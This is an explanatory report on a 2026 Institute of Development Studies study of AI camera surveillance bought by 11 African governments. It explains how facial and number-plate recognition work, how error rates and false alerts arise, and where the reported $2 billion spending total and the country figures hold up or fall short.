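# The 2026 Institute of Development Studies report on AI surveillance spending by 11 African governments

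## What did the March 2026 report study and find?

The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart City Surveillance in Africa* is a study of camera networks that 11 African governments have installed in streets and other public places. The countries are Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Their governments have spent a total of at least $2 billion on the networks, and most of the equipment came from Chinese companies. The institute (IDS), a research and teaching body in Brighton, England, published the study with the African Digital Rights Network (ADRN) on 12 March 2026.

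The study examines smart-city surveillance, which combines networked cameras in public places, software that analyses their images, and a central control room, or command centre, where police or security staff can see camera feeds, alerts and databases together. An ordinary security camera only records, so someone has to go through the footage, but in these systems software analyses it first. Facial recognition turns a face image into numbers and compares them with stored faces to suggest who the person is. Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) reads vehicle plates from camera images and logs the time and place. Both can check passers-by or vehicles against a watchlist, which is a stored set of faces or plates.

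Governments often buy all of this at once as a safe-city package, in which a vendor supplies the cameras, software, communications network, control centre, training and maintenance, frequently with a loan. In this trade, "safe city" and "smart city" mean the same kind of project, as Nyabiage notes in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*.

### The authors and their earlier work

IDS convenes ADRN, a network of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries, according to the institute's announcement of the study, which the news agency Inter Press Service (IPS) carried as *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Researchers from the network wrote the country reports, and Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts edited them. Wakabi heads the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a policy organisation in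 Kampala, Uganda. Roberts co-founded the network and was a research fellow at IDS for years; IDS describes him in the 2026 announcement as an independent digital rights researcher. The Open Society Foundation, George Soros's grant-making organisation, paid for the work, according to *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update.

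Several of the report's researchers also campaign for limits on state surveillance, and they held that view before they began studying the 11 countries. That is a reason to judge their conclusions separately from the evidence they documented, but not to discount the evidence.

The network had already studied part of this subject in the Institute of Development Studies' *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (2023), which covered Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. The Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic investor, supported that study. The researchers used public sources: government data sets, export licence portals, procurement notices, civil society databases of contracts, company press releases, academic articles and news coverage. They sorted what they found into five types of technology: internet interception, mobile phone interception, social media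 surveillance, safe-city systems and biometric identification.

According to the study's press release, the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), the five governments were spending at least $1 billion a year across all five types. Nigeria alone had known contracts worth at least $2.7 billion over about a decade, or $12 per citizen. German, Italian and Israeli firms were the main exporters of malware for hacking phones, and American and British firms led in social media surveillance. In phone and internet interception, the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE were taking over a market that American and European companies had long held. The release described Chinese companies as dominant only in the surveillance of public space.

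The book *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (2025), by Abraham, Abrougui and colleagues, followed in June 2025 and is free to read online. Its editors are Roberts and Admire Mare, a media scholar at the University of Johannesburg. Six chapters each cover one country (Ghana, Egypt, Zambia, Malawi, Kenya and Nigeria), and another covers the suppliers. Each country chapter opens with a political history of surveillance under colonial rule and after independence, to explain what drives surveillance purchases today.

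The 2026 study covers a wider geographic area than these two works but a much narrower subject. Seven of its 11 countries (Algeria, Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda and Zimbabwe) appear in neither the 2023 study nor the book's country chapters. It also tries to give the cost, number of cameras and supplier nations of one technology for each country, which allows comparisons between governments that the earlier case studies did not.

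### Scope and method

The 2026 study covers only one of the five types of technology in the 2023 study: cameras in public space, the recognition of faces and number plates, and the analysis of both in command centres. It excludes spyware, phone interception and social media monitoring. In the 2023 release, Gregory Gondwe, an investigative journalist in Malawi whom police arrested in April 2022, said that officers had been tracking his phone conversations and knew exactly where he was. The 2026 study would cover such a case only if a street camera had played a part. Biometric identity databases are a borderline case, since a camera network can use them to identify people by their faces.

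The study's scope affects two of its headline results, the spending total and the prominence of China. Nigeria's $470 million for smart-city systems is roughly a sixth of the $2.7 billion in surveillance contracts that the 2023 study attributed to the country, though the two totals come from different years and methods. The 2026 figure is therefore far too low to use as an estimate of Africa's total surveillance spending. The study was also limited to the part of the market in which the network had already found Chinese companies to be dominant, and it is subtitled as a map of Chinese AI surveillance. Chinese dominance in camera networks looks well supported, but it doesn't follow that China is the main source of surveillance technology in general for these 11 governments. A study of phone-hacking tools in the same countries might well have produced a different list of exporters.

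The Institute of Development Studies describes the study as a set of detailed country reports by expert researchers who draw on "contextual experience of their own countries". They used public accounts to study spending and court records, among other sources, to study the effect on crime. Local authors can connect a contract to the politics around it, which is hard to do from a database of tenders. A drawback is that the evidence is somewhat uneven. According to the announcement that IPS carried, no spending figures were available for two of the countries, and the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete.

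The same announcement gives no criteria for choosing the 11 countries. All of them had already installed smart-city systems, so the sample can show what tends to happen after a government buys one, but not how common the systems are among Africa's 55 countries. The 2026 study omits Ghana and Morocco, which had each spent more than $250 million on Chinese safe-city systems, according to the 2023 release. It also omits Malawi, the only one of the five countries covered in 2023 to have turned down the Chinese package. Including Malawi might have shown how a government comes to refuse.

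### The findings

The main findings are these:

- The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on recognising faces and tracking cars in public space. Ozibo (2026), in *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*, gives the slightly higher total of the title and counts 35,542 smart cameras in ten of the countries as of 2025, with no number for Zimbabwe.
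- Chinese companies supplied every one of the 11 countries, and Chinese banks financed most of the purchases with soft loans, meaning loans on easier terms than the market offers. Many were also tied loans, which the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country.
- The systems have been in place for between five and ten years, and the researchers found no compelling evidence that they have reduced terrorism or serious crime.
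- None of the 11 countries has a legal framework that can balance warranted surveillance against the state's human rights commitments.
- Governments have turned the systems on political opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters.
- Without safeguards, the countries risk falling into digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology by a state to monitor, repress or manipulate people and so keep its hold on power.

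These statements rest on very different kinds of evidence. An outsider could check the claims about supply and spending where records exist. One figure appears inconsistent with the network's earlier work. The 2023 release put Zambia among the countries that had spent over $250 million on Chinese safe-city systems, while the 2026 figure for Zambia in Ozibo is $210 million. An outsider could also check whether a law exists, although whether it is "adequate" is a judgement. Biometric Update reports the narrower, more definite finding that almost all the countries lack dedicated legislation on public cameras, facial recognition or AI.

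According to the passage that Ozibo quotes, court records "did not show a significant number of prosecutions secured with surveillance footage". This is only a partial test of the systems' effect on crime, because court records don't capture crimes that cameras deterred. Roberts also told the magazine *Jeune Afrique* that the team saw no effort in any of the countries to measure whether the systems work, a remark repeated by ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. If nobody has measured the effect, the lack of evidence for a benefit is only weak evidence that there is none. It does count against governments that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the systems and justified the spending by public safety.

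The claim that governments use the technology against their critics is stronger in some accounts than in others. According to the announcement carried by IPS, government critics in Zimbabwe fear that the state uses facial recognition to target them. Wakabi went further in an April 2026 interview with CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil society groups, published as *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. He said that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use the technology to suppress dissent, and that they identify and monitor activists even after a protest has ended. On Mozambique, he was more cautious than the announcement, which presents it as a research finding that cameras stand where the political opposition is concentrated. Wakabi said only that this has "reportedly" happened and that it suggests targeting. Fears, camera locations and documented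 arrests are different grades of evidence, so the claim has to be judged country by country.

The sources also differ on the security threat that the systems are supposed to meet. According to the announcement, Zambia and Senegal have no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges. In the CIVICUS interview, they have "relatively low terrorism threats", which is easier to defend and still supports the point that the spending looks out of proportion to the danger.

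Scale matters because the editors' central objection is legal. Human rights law permits interference with privacy only if it has a basis in law (legality), the state needs it for a legitimate aim (necessity), and its harm does not outweigh its benefit (proportionality). Wakabi concludes that mass surveillance of public space in these countries fails this test. Roberts argues that unregulated surveillance also has a chilling effect, in which even people no camera has picked out give up lawful speech, protest or association because they fear being watched and punished.

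Neither editor objects to all surveillance. Roberts accepts that the public interest can justify a state's use of digital tools to watch terrorists and the worst criminals, but objects to training thousands of cameras on people not suspected of any crime. The remedies in the 2026 study are consistent with that position and include dedicated laws, prior court warrants and independent oversight. Wakabi also wants a human rights impact assessment, which examines, before a system is deployed, which rights it could harm and how to prevent that. These proposals are more limited than the network's position in 2023, when it called for abolishing rights-violating surveillance technologies and ending the funding of mass surveillance. They are based on the assumption that most of the existing cameras will remain.

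## How does a smart-city surveillance system identify people?

Cars are easier for a smart-city surveillance system to identify than people, because they display registration numbers that software can read. With a person, the software can only measure how closely their face resembles faces already in a database, and whoever runs the system has to decide how close a resemblance counts as a match.

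### From a face to an alert

Grother (2026) explains how face recognition works in *Face Recognition*. He works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests recognition software from developers around the world. The software finds the face in an image and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The software compares this template with a stored one and calculates a similarity score.

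The owner of the system sets a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more of the people on the watchlist. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others a scale from 300 to 10,000. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the match is 90% likely to be right.

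A phone that unlocks for its owner uses one-to-one matching. Someone claims to be the owner, and the software checks their face against one stored face. A street camera needs one-to-many matching, because a passerby has made no claim and the software must compare their face with every face on the list. This is harder because, if the person isn't on the list, the software has to give every entry a low score.

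A longer watchlist generally gives the software more chances to make a mistake. If the software makes N separate comparisons, each with a chance m of a false match, the chance that an unlisted passer-by triggers an alert is 1 − (1 − m)^N. If m is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1% with 1,000 people on the watchlist and about 9.5% with 100,000. Some products search in a different way and don't follow this formula exactly.

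When a score reaches the threshold, the system sends an alert to the command centre, typically with the camera image next to the stored photograph. An operator decides whether to dismiss it, keep watching or send officers. Roberts (2023), in *Safety and regulating risks*, wrote that a human who can override such a system is a solution that "has proven itself effective". However, Grother presents evidence that people are poor at comparing photographs of strangers, and worse when they are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar population. Current software is far better at the task. A careful operator with enough time and training can still catch some errors by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures.

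### Reading number plates

Once the software has read the car's plate, it only has to check whether that exact number is on a watchlist, whereas comparing faces produces a similarity score that has to be interpreted. Drivers also have to keep their plates visible, while the woman can partly hide her face by wearing a hat or looking down.

Plate reading can also go wrong. Dirt can hide a character, software can confuse similar characters, and criminals copy the plates of other people's cars. Even a correct reading identifies only the vehicle. The vehicle register gives the owner's name, but the owner may have lent the car to someone else.

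### Live alerts and searches of stored footage

Live alerts work only for people the police have already put on a list. Police can also search stored footage after an event, in two ways.

In one kind of search, police have an image of an unknown person, perhaps from the scene of a robbery, and compare it with a database of named faces. The software usually applies no threshold here. It returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, eight for example, for a human reviewer to check. If the person isn't in the database, all eight are wrong, which is why Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in this case at 100%. Avoiding a false match then depends entirely on the reviewer. Grother cites two American cases in which the process failed and police arrested the wrong person, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

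In the other form, police have a photograph of a known person and search recorded street footage for her. She need not have been on a watchlist when the camera filmed her, so police who become interested in someone on Wednesday can find her at a lawful march the previous Saturday. They can search as far back as the footage is kept, which in Mauritius, where Huawei supplied the national system, was 30 days, according to Huawei's *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* (2018).

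### Why most alerts can be false

Even software that rarely errs can produce more false alerts during live surveillance than there are people on the watchlist to find. Those people are a tiny fraction of everyone who passes the cameras, and a small error rate applied to a very large crowd still produces many false alerts.

In a hypothetical city, cameras capture 1,000,000 faces a day, 50 of which belong to people on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 50, which gives 45 correct alerts. If it also raises a false alert for 0.1% of the other faces, that adds about 1,000 false alerts, for a total of roughly 1,045. The command centre would receive an alert every 83 seconds on average, and only about 4% of the alerts would be correct.

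Lowering the false alert rate to 0.001% reduces false alerts to about 10 a day. With the same 45 true alerts, about 82% of alerts are then correct. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| False alert rate | Listed people passing | Share detected | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 90% | about 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
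| 0.01% | 50 | 90% | about 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 90% | about 10 | 45 | 82% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 60% | about 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 90% | about 10 | 4 or 5 | 31% |

A stricter threshold also makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find, which the fourth row takes into account. In the last row, the software is as good as in the third, but fewer wanted people pass, so most alerts are false again. Judging a system therefore requires knowing how many wanted people actually walk by, as well as its error rate.

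The table understates the problem in two ways. First, false alerts fall more often on people who resemble someone on the list, so the same man may set off one camera after another on his way to work every day. Second, a "true" alert shows only that the person is on the list, which may include people who have done nothing wrong.

Such errors have occurred in practice. NIST cites Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2023 that the system had generated thousands of false matches.

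### How accurate is current software?

The best products are now very accurate on good photographs. NEC (2026), a Japanese company, announced that its software had an error rate of 0.06% when searching still photographs of 12 million people in the February 2026 edition of NIST's test. By August, the French company IDEMIA had taken first place in that test, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which gave no error rate. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* lists a best miss rate of 0.12% from an older round, so the leading figure has halved since then.

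The 0.06% is the share of people in the database whom the software failed to find. NIST measures it at a threshold where 0.3% of searches for people not in the database produce a false match. Applied directly to a million faces a day, that rate would mean 3,000 false alerts a day.

That calculation overestimates false alerts for a city, because a city's watchlist would normally be far shorter than 12 million. If false matches fell in proportion to the length of the list, a watchlist of 10,000 would give two or three false alerts per million faces, fewer than in any row of the table. The best software, working on police photographs with a short list, would largely solve the problem of false alerts. How close a street system comes to this depends on the product, its age and the images it receives.

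Accuracy varies a good deal between products. In the older results, Neurotechnology's software missed 0.65% of people, while the leading product missed 0.12%. Biometric Update's 2026 article *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a product ranked 112th of more than 350 failed to match about 1.1% of pairs of border photographs in a one-to-one test.

An algorithm's age matters even more. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match, while two from 2014 found none. He lists outdated algorithms as a risk and advises buyers to write regular updates into their contracts. A network installed in 2018 will keep its 2018 error rates unless someone pays for new software.

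### Why street images do worse

The photographs in the leading tests are much easier to match than a frame from a street camera. The visa-style pictures that NIST uses, for example, come from a dedicated camera with an attendant present, and the subject faces forward in good light without glasses. A street camera films people from above while they are moving, partly hidden by others, lit from one side and often far away.

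Grother describes recognition as reliable only within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution. Outside that range, the software misses more people and can also produce more false matches. Very small or blurred faces lack the detail that distinguishes one person from another, and in one of his examples a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a different person. Turning the head away from the camera also raised both kinds of error. A city that puts cheap cameras too far apart could therefore miss more suspects and stop more innocent people.

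The range of photographs that face recognition can handle is widening, though. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it in 2026 with ten programs. They could find him from a picture taken in full profile. The demonstration used only one man's photographs, so it doesn't establish an error rate, and the programs still failed on some of his more difficult pictures.

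NIST separately tests face recognition on people who don't know that a camera is recording them. Its 2017 report, *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, covered surveillance video and narrow passages where people walk towards a camera. A successor test, which began in 2024, adds conditions closer to those in a city, such as outdoor light from one direction, cameras high above the ground and distances of more than 300 metres. ROC (2024), an American developer, urged NIST to include this test in its regular rankings and said that errors on such images were still falling very quickly. The NEC and IDEMIA results come from still photographs, so they are weak evidence of how either company's product would perform on a busy road.

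None of the figures so far was measured on a street in Africa. NIST tests prototypes that developers submit, using its own collections of photographs, so its results don't cover an installed system with its particular cameras, settings and operators. Roberts observed that no government in the 2026 study had tried to measure whether its system works, so even the police who act on the alerts in Lagos or Kampala may not know the false alert rate.

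### Error rates for African faces

Many face recognition products produce false matches more often for Africans than for Europeans. In tests published in 2019, NIST found the highest false match rates among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest among Eastern Europeans. Rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

Newer software still shows the pattern. Grother reports how often one program wrongly matched photographs of two different men, both aged 20 to 35 and born in the same country. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate was about 1 in 24,000 pairs for Poland, 1 in 2,700 for Kenya, 1 in 2,200 for Nigeria and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana.

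These differences matter more when the software searches a list. Suppose an unlisted man walks past a camera that checks faces against a watchlist of 1,000 young men of his age and nationality. By the formula above, he would trigger a false alert about 4% of the time if everyone were Polish and about 36% of the time if everyone were Nigerian. No sensible operator would use such a loose threshold for live alerts, and a stricter one would reduce both numbers. But the comparison shows how a system can produce many more false alerts than expected if its supplier chose the threshold using faces from another part of the world.

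The size of the gap depends heavily on the product. In the one-to-many results that NIST highlights, the false alert rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women in one case and no more than 3 times in another. The test database held 10,675 West African women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so the West African women had fewer lookalikes to match, and group size doesn't explain their higher rate. NIST cautions that the figures don't apply to databases with a different mix of people. In its 2019 summary, NIST noted that the products with the smallest differences between groups in one-to-many searches were among the most accurate, so a government doesn't have to choose between accuracy and similar error rates across groups.

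Poor photographs and unsuitable training data cause different errors. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, under-exposure of dark skin makes software fail to recognize people, and better lighting or camera settings can reduce these failures. False matches between people of the same group occur even in excellent photographs, partly because developers trained the software on too few faces from that group.

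Roberts has argued that the mistakes fall disproportionately on people with black or brown skin, which amounts to automated racial profiling. That describes London or San Francisco better than Lagos, where most people on the watchlist and most people in the street belong to the same broad population. In Lagos, the system would probably produce more false alerts for everybody. The police could reduce them by testing the system on local faces and raising the threshold, but they would then miss more wanted people. Error rates would still differ by age and sex.

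### What links to other databases add

A watchlist lets the police identify people they are already looking for, but linking the cameras to a national register lets them identify almost anyone. ADF Magazine reports that the software can compare footage with identity registers, administrative files, driving licences and telephone records. Huawei and ZTE call the command centre that combines these data a "city brain".

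The system could match the face of the woman in the street to the photograph on her identity record, which gives her name and address. Where the law requires people to register their SIM cards, a search for her name could then find her phone number, and the phone company's records would show whom she calls. The driving-licence and vehicle registers could identify her car, and a search for its number plate would show every place where a plate reader has logged it. These later searches use names and numbers, so the system doesn't need to recognise her face again. If the original face match was wrong, they would add a stranger's phone and car records to her file.

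Such mistakes are more likely with a register than with a short watchlist, because the software compares each face with millions of others instead of thousands. Old photographs can also cause errors. In a NIST test that Grother describes, one program failed to identify 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens. Many people first get an identity document at around that age. Twins also cause errors, and by Grother's figures about 3% of people in West Africa are twins.

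A smart-city surveillance system gets people's names from registers and their movements from stored sightings. Each time a camera recognises a face or reads a number plate, it can create a short record of the person or vehicle, the place and the time. Sorted by time, these records show a route. Over several weeks, they show where a person sleeps, works and prays, and whom they regularly meet. Heidi Swart, a South African journalist who studies surveillance, told ADF Magazine that the stored data can give "an accurate map of a person's movements over time".

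Software can group sightings of similar faces before anyone has identified the person, and someone can add a name later. Text records of these sightings take up far less space than video, so the authorities could keep them long after deleting the footage. A 30-day limit on video therefore doesn't guarantee that the authorities will delete their records of a journey after 30 days.

### Installed cameras and working recognition

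A complete system can do all of this, but a purchase contract is only weak evidence that a particular city does. A "smart" camera is often just a good camera connected to a network, and recognizing people usually requires additional software, enough computing power and a database to search. Swart makes the same distinction when she says that "you can enable" such cameras with facial recognition.

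In Mauritius, Huawei listed 4,000 high-definition cameras at 2,000 sites and, as a separate item, 300 checkpoints that read number plates. It said that the country's older cameras, installed in 2010, had too low a resolution for "intelligent applications", but its description of the new system doesn't mention facial recognition. Neither does Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City*, which refers to "image-based investigations" and the surveillance of suspicious vehicles. These documents therefore don't establish that the 4,000 cameras can recognise faces. They don't rule it out either, since a paper from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, calls the project "shrouded in opacity" from the outset.

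Plate reading is also often limited to a small part of a network. Roberts reports that the second phase of Ghana's project had 8,400 cameras but only 50 plate-reading devices, all at checkpoints. A national camera total is therefore a poor guide to how many places can identify a car.

Some installed cameras may not work. They need electricity, a data connection, a clean lens and repairs, and the servers that record and analyse their footage can break down or fill up. The number of cameras a government bought is an upper limit on the number in use, and can be well above it a few years later. Evidence of use would include current software licences, maintenance logs, records of searches or court testimony about how the police identified a suspect.

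Residents can't tell from the street which functions are running, and an operator can turn on recognition later without touching the camera. Even where the police have no live facial recognition today, they can run facial recognition on any footage they still hold.

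## Where does the $2 billion figure come from?

The $2 billion is the sum of national figures that the researchers took from public accounts and known contracts. Ozibo reproduces the study's country table, and *Nigeria leads Africa in $2.1 Billion AI surveillance spending* (Ijeoma, 2026) lists the same numbers. The last column and bottom row of the table below are calculated from them.

| Country | Reported cost | Smart cameras | Cost per camera |
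|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $470 million | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | $456 million | 4,143 | $110,000 |
| Kenya | $219 million | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | $210 million | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | $189 million | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | $167 million | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | $147 million | 450 | $327,000 |
| Egypt | $58 million | 6,000 | $10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | $10 million | not given | – |
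| Algeria | not given | 5,000 | – |
| Rwanda | not given | 849 | – |
| Sum | $1,926 million | 35,542 | – |

The camera numbers in the table add up to the published total of 35,542, but the costs add up to $1.926 billion, which is $174 million less than the $2.1 billion that both articles give. Neither article explains the gap. The larger figure may include spending that the table leaves out, or the researchers may have revised an entry without changing the total. The institute's announcement gives the figure as "at least" $2 billion, and Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives it as "more than" $2 billion. Roberts came closest to the table's sum when he told *Jeune Afrique*, as ADF Magazine reports, that the team had identified "nearly $2 billion" in contracts.

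The study's average is also puzzling. Nigeria Communications Week's *Nigeria Spends $470m on AI-powered Surveillance Devices* quotes it as "in the region of $240m per country", but dividing $1.926 billion by all 11 countries gives $175 million, and dividing it by the nine with a known cost gives $214 million. The average is $240 million only if Zimbabwe is also left out, which leaves $1.916 billion across eight countries. The average is a poor guide to what a typical country spent, because Nigeria and Mauritius account for 48% of the money. The median of the nine is Uganda's $189 million.

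### Why the cost per camera varies so much

Senegal appears to have paid about $334,000 per camera, roughly 35 times as much as Egypt. A street camera costs far less than that, so most of the money must have gone on the rest of the safe-city package, much of which costs about the same however many cameras the government buys.

Suppose the shared equipment costs $100 million and each camera costs $10,000 to buy and install. A network of 500 cameras then costs $105 million, or $210,000 per camera, while a network of 5,000 costs $150 million, or $30,000 per camera. A high cost per camera can therefore reflect a small network, and is weak evidence of overcharging or corruption. An auditor looking for either would need an itemised contract to compare with what other buyers paid for the same items.

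The ratio also assumes that the cost and the number of cameras in each row describe the same project. For Nigeria, they probably don't.

### What Nigeria bought for $470 million

Nigeria's figure matches the price of one contract the federal government signed with the Chinese company ZTE in August 2010. *Nigeria Emerges as Africa's Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* (Onyeagoro, 2026) identifies the project as the National Public Security Communication System. The state-owned Export-Import Bank of China lent $399.5 million, or 85% of the price, and Nigeria paid the remaining $70.5 million.

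As its name suggests, the system was mainly for communication. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer's credit*, an entry in an American database of Chinese development finance, describes five parts:

- a national radio and telephone network with 675 base stations and room for 1.5 million subscriber lines
- about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja, the capital, and Lagos, the largest city
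- video conferencing between police commands and headquarters
- police databases
- an emergency call system.

The entry doesn't mention facial recognition or number plate recognition, and the contract predates the accurate facial recognition software of the past decade. The study still describes the whole $470 million as spending on those two technologies.

The cameras were probably a small part of the cost. Tiamiyu Ahmed-Rufai, a former head of the state satellite company that was a consultant on the project, told a Senate hearing in 2016 that video surveillance made up less than 8% of the system, according to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper. If he meant 8% of the cost, the cameras and their equipment came to less than $38 million, or $19,000 for each of the 2,000 cameras. He had helped manage the project and had an interest in defending it, but the list of components makes his claim plausible.

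The 10,000 cameras in the table are five times the number in AidData's description and may come from a different scheme. Onyeagoro reports that Lagos State, which has its own government and budget, installed about 13,000 cameras under a programme launched in 2016 and added 10,000 with facial recognition in 2019. If the table's figure comes from that 2019 addition, Nigeria's row combines the price of a federal police network with the cameras of a state government and leaves out whatever Lagos paid, so the $47,000 per camera is meaningless.

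Nigeria's federal contract was 15 years old by 2025, and the network had been out of use for most of that time, but some later coverage has made the purchase sound recent. ADF Magazine wrote in April 2026 that Nigeria had topped the list of purchases "in 2025" by spending $470 million on 10,000 smart cameras.

According to BusinessDay, ZTE's system passed preliminary tests in December 2012 and parts of it ran from January to June 2013. The government then failed to pay for diesel at the base stations, and by early 2014 the national network had effectively shut down. According to a newspaper column republished in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025), police officers told members of the House of Representatives visiting the Abuja control centre in 2016 that 40 of 1,000 cameras were online. Fortune (2016) concluded that the project had "come to next to nothing". Vandals and road accidents destroyed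 much of what remained. In 2023 the government appointed a private company to repair and run the network, but BusinessDay found it still largely dormant in December 2025.

Nigerians disagree about who is to blame. ZTE's managing director said in 2016 that the company had delivered what the contract required, according to Nigeria Communications Week's *$470m CCTV Project*. Ahmed-Rufai blamed the government, comparing its conduct to "buying a new car and refusing to provide money to buy fuel". One legislator alleged that ZTE had installed substandard cameras. The head of the public procurement bureau said the government had awarded the contract without the legally required certificate. These explanations are compatible, since a system can be both badly procured and short of diesel.

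The House voted in October 2025 to investigate the project again. At a 2026 hearing that Ekpa reported for the Nigerian newspaper Peoples Daily, ZTE's representative couldn't say whether the system worked, and the committee told the central bank to suspend payments to the company. Legislators also disputed where the cameras were. ZTE said Abuja and Lagos, while one member cited ministry records of installations in Edo State. The inquiry was still open on 10 November 2026, when Diarra (2026), in *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme*, listed what the money had bought among the matters in question. (Legislators usually put the price at $460 million, but the loan and Nigeria's share add up to $470 million.)

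So the largest entry in the table is a real expense, but it isn't evidence that Nigeria has the continent's largest working network of smart cameras. The number of federal cameras working today is unknown and may be close to zero. Lagos State's cameras are separate, and their condition can't be judged from the federal network's failure.

### Who supplied Egypt's 6,000 cameras?

Egypt's row refers to the American company Honeywell, which won a tender in December 2018 to build a surveillance system for the New Administrative Capital, a city the government is building in the desert east of Cairo. Daily News Egypt's *Honeywell signs New Administrative Capital security systems agreement* (2019) reported that the company would install more than 6,000 cameras, linked wirelessly to a command centre, and that the system should be running by early 2020. Honeywell said in an announcement carried by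 the business news site Zawya that software would monitor crowds and traffic and detect incidents such as theft.

The reported cost matches the table less closely than the cameras do. A spokesman for the city's developer put the contract at $31 million, according to EnterpriseAM, an Egyptian business newsletter. That is just over half of the $58 million in the table. The $27 million difference could come from a later phase, a different project or a higher estimate of the same contract.

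The study nevertheless counts Egypt among the countries with Chinese suppliers, as the South China Morning Post notes. Both accounts can be true, because Chinese companies may have equipped other places in Egypt or sold components for Honeywell's system. Ozibo's summary of the study also lists the United States as a supplier to one of the 11 countries, presumably Egypt. Roberts knew about the contract, and in Context's *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital* he called supplying such technology to the Egyptian government "impossible to defend morally". The article added that Honeywell had issued no updates on the project since announcing it, so the planned 6,000 cameras may not all have been installed.

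CIVICUS introduced its interview with Wakabi by saying that the 11 governments had spent over $2 billion on "Chinese-built surveillance infrastructure". That description is too broad, because the total includes Egypt's main documented system, which is Honeywell's and not Chinese-built. The error is small in money, since Honeywell's $31 million is under 2% of the total, but it matters more for the camera count, because Egypt's 6,000 cameras are 17% of all those in the table.

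### Is the true total higher or lower?

The study gives four reasons why the true total must be higher than its figure. Governments often keep surveillance spending secret, two of the 11 countries have no published figures, the accounts of the other nine are incomplete, and the study leaves out 44 of Africa's 55 countries. The last reason is true, but it affects only an estimate for the whole continent, not the total for these 11 countries.

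There is good evidence for the other three, especially in Nigeria. In *Part I* of an investigation for the Center for Collaborative Investigative Journalism, Amzat (2026) found that security spending had grown rapidly over more than a decade, and critics told him that agencies had bought much of their surveillance technology in secret. Even when a contract is public, its supporting records may not exist. In 2023 a court ordered the federal government to name every company that had received money from the ZTE project. The finance ministry replied in May 2026 that it had no detailed records of local subcontractors, according to ITEdgeNews' *SERAP Presses Federal Government Over Abuja CCTV Spending*.

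Contract prices also leave out some of what a government pays. By the end of 2020, Nigeria had paid $89 million in interest on the ZTE loan, which brings the cost of the project to at least $559 million. The table understates older contracts too, because it adds dollars from 2010 to dollars from much later without adjusting for inflation. AidData values the $399.5 million loan at $514 million in 2023 prices.

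Other features of the figure could make it too high:

- A contract's value is what a government agreed to pay, which may be more than it has paid. This isn't a problem for Nigeria, where the Chinese bank paid out the whole loan between 2011 and 2013. It could be one for Egypt, where nobody has published evidence that Honeywell finished the work.
- Some contracts cover equipment that has little to do with cameras. If Ahmed-Rufai's 8% refers to cost, about $432 million of Nigeria's money went on radios, telephone lines, databases and video calls. Without it, the sum for the nine countries falls to roughly $1.5 billion.
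- Some of the systems don't work. The money is still gone, so failed projects belong in a total of spending, but they shouldn't count towards how much surveillance a government can carry out.

The second point is the most serious, because the study presents its total as spending on facial recognition and car tracking. Command centres and data networks belong in that total because the cameras can't work without them, but a national police radio network doesn't.

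The 11 governments have probably spent more than $2 billion, as the researchers say, because the costs missing from the table probably outweigh this $432 million excess. The table gives no cost for 5,849 cameras in Algeria and Rwanda, and it probably also leaves out the cost of the 10,000 facial recognition cameras in Lagos. Those 15,849 cameras would make up for the excess if they cost about $27,000 each, including their share of shared equipment. Every country in the table except Egypt paid more than that. IPS carried the stronger claim that the real total is "certainly higher", but the total would be below $2 billion if Algeria and Lagos paid Egyptian prices.

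The same check shows that spending by Algeria and Rwanda, the two countries without figures, is very uncertain. Together they would have spent about $57 million at Egypt's cost per camera, or almost $2 billion at Senegal's.

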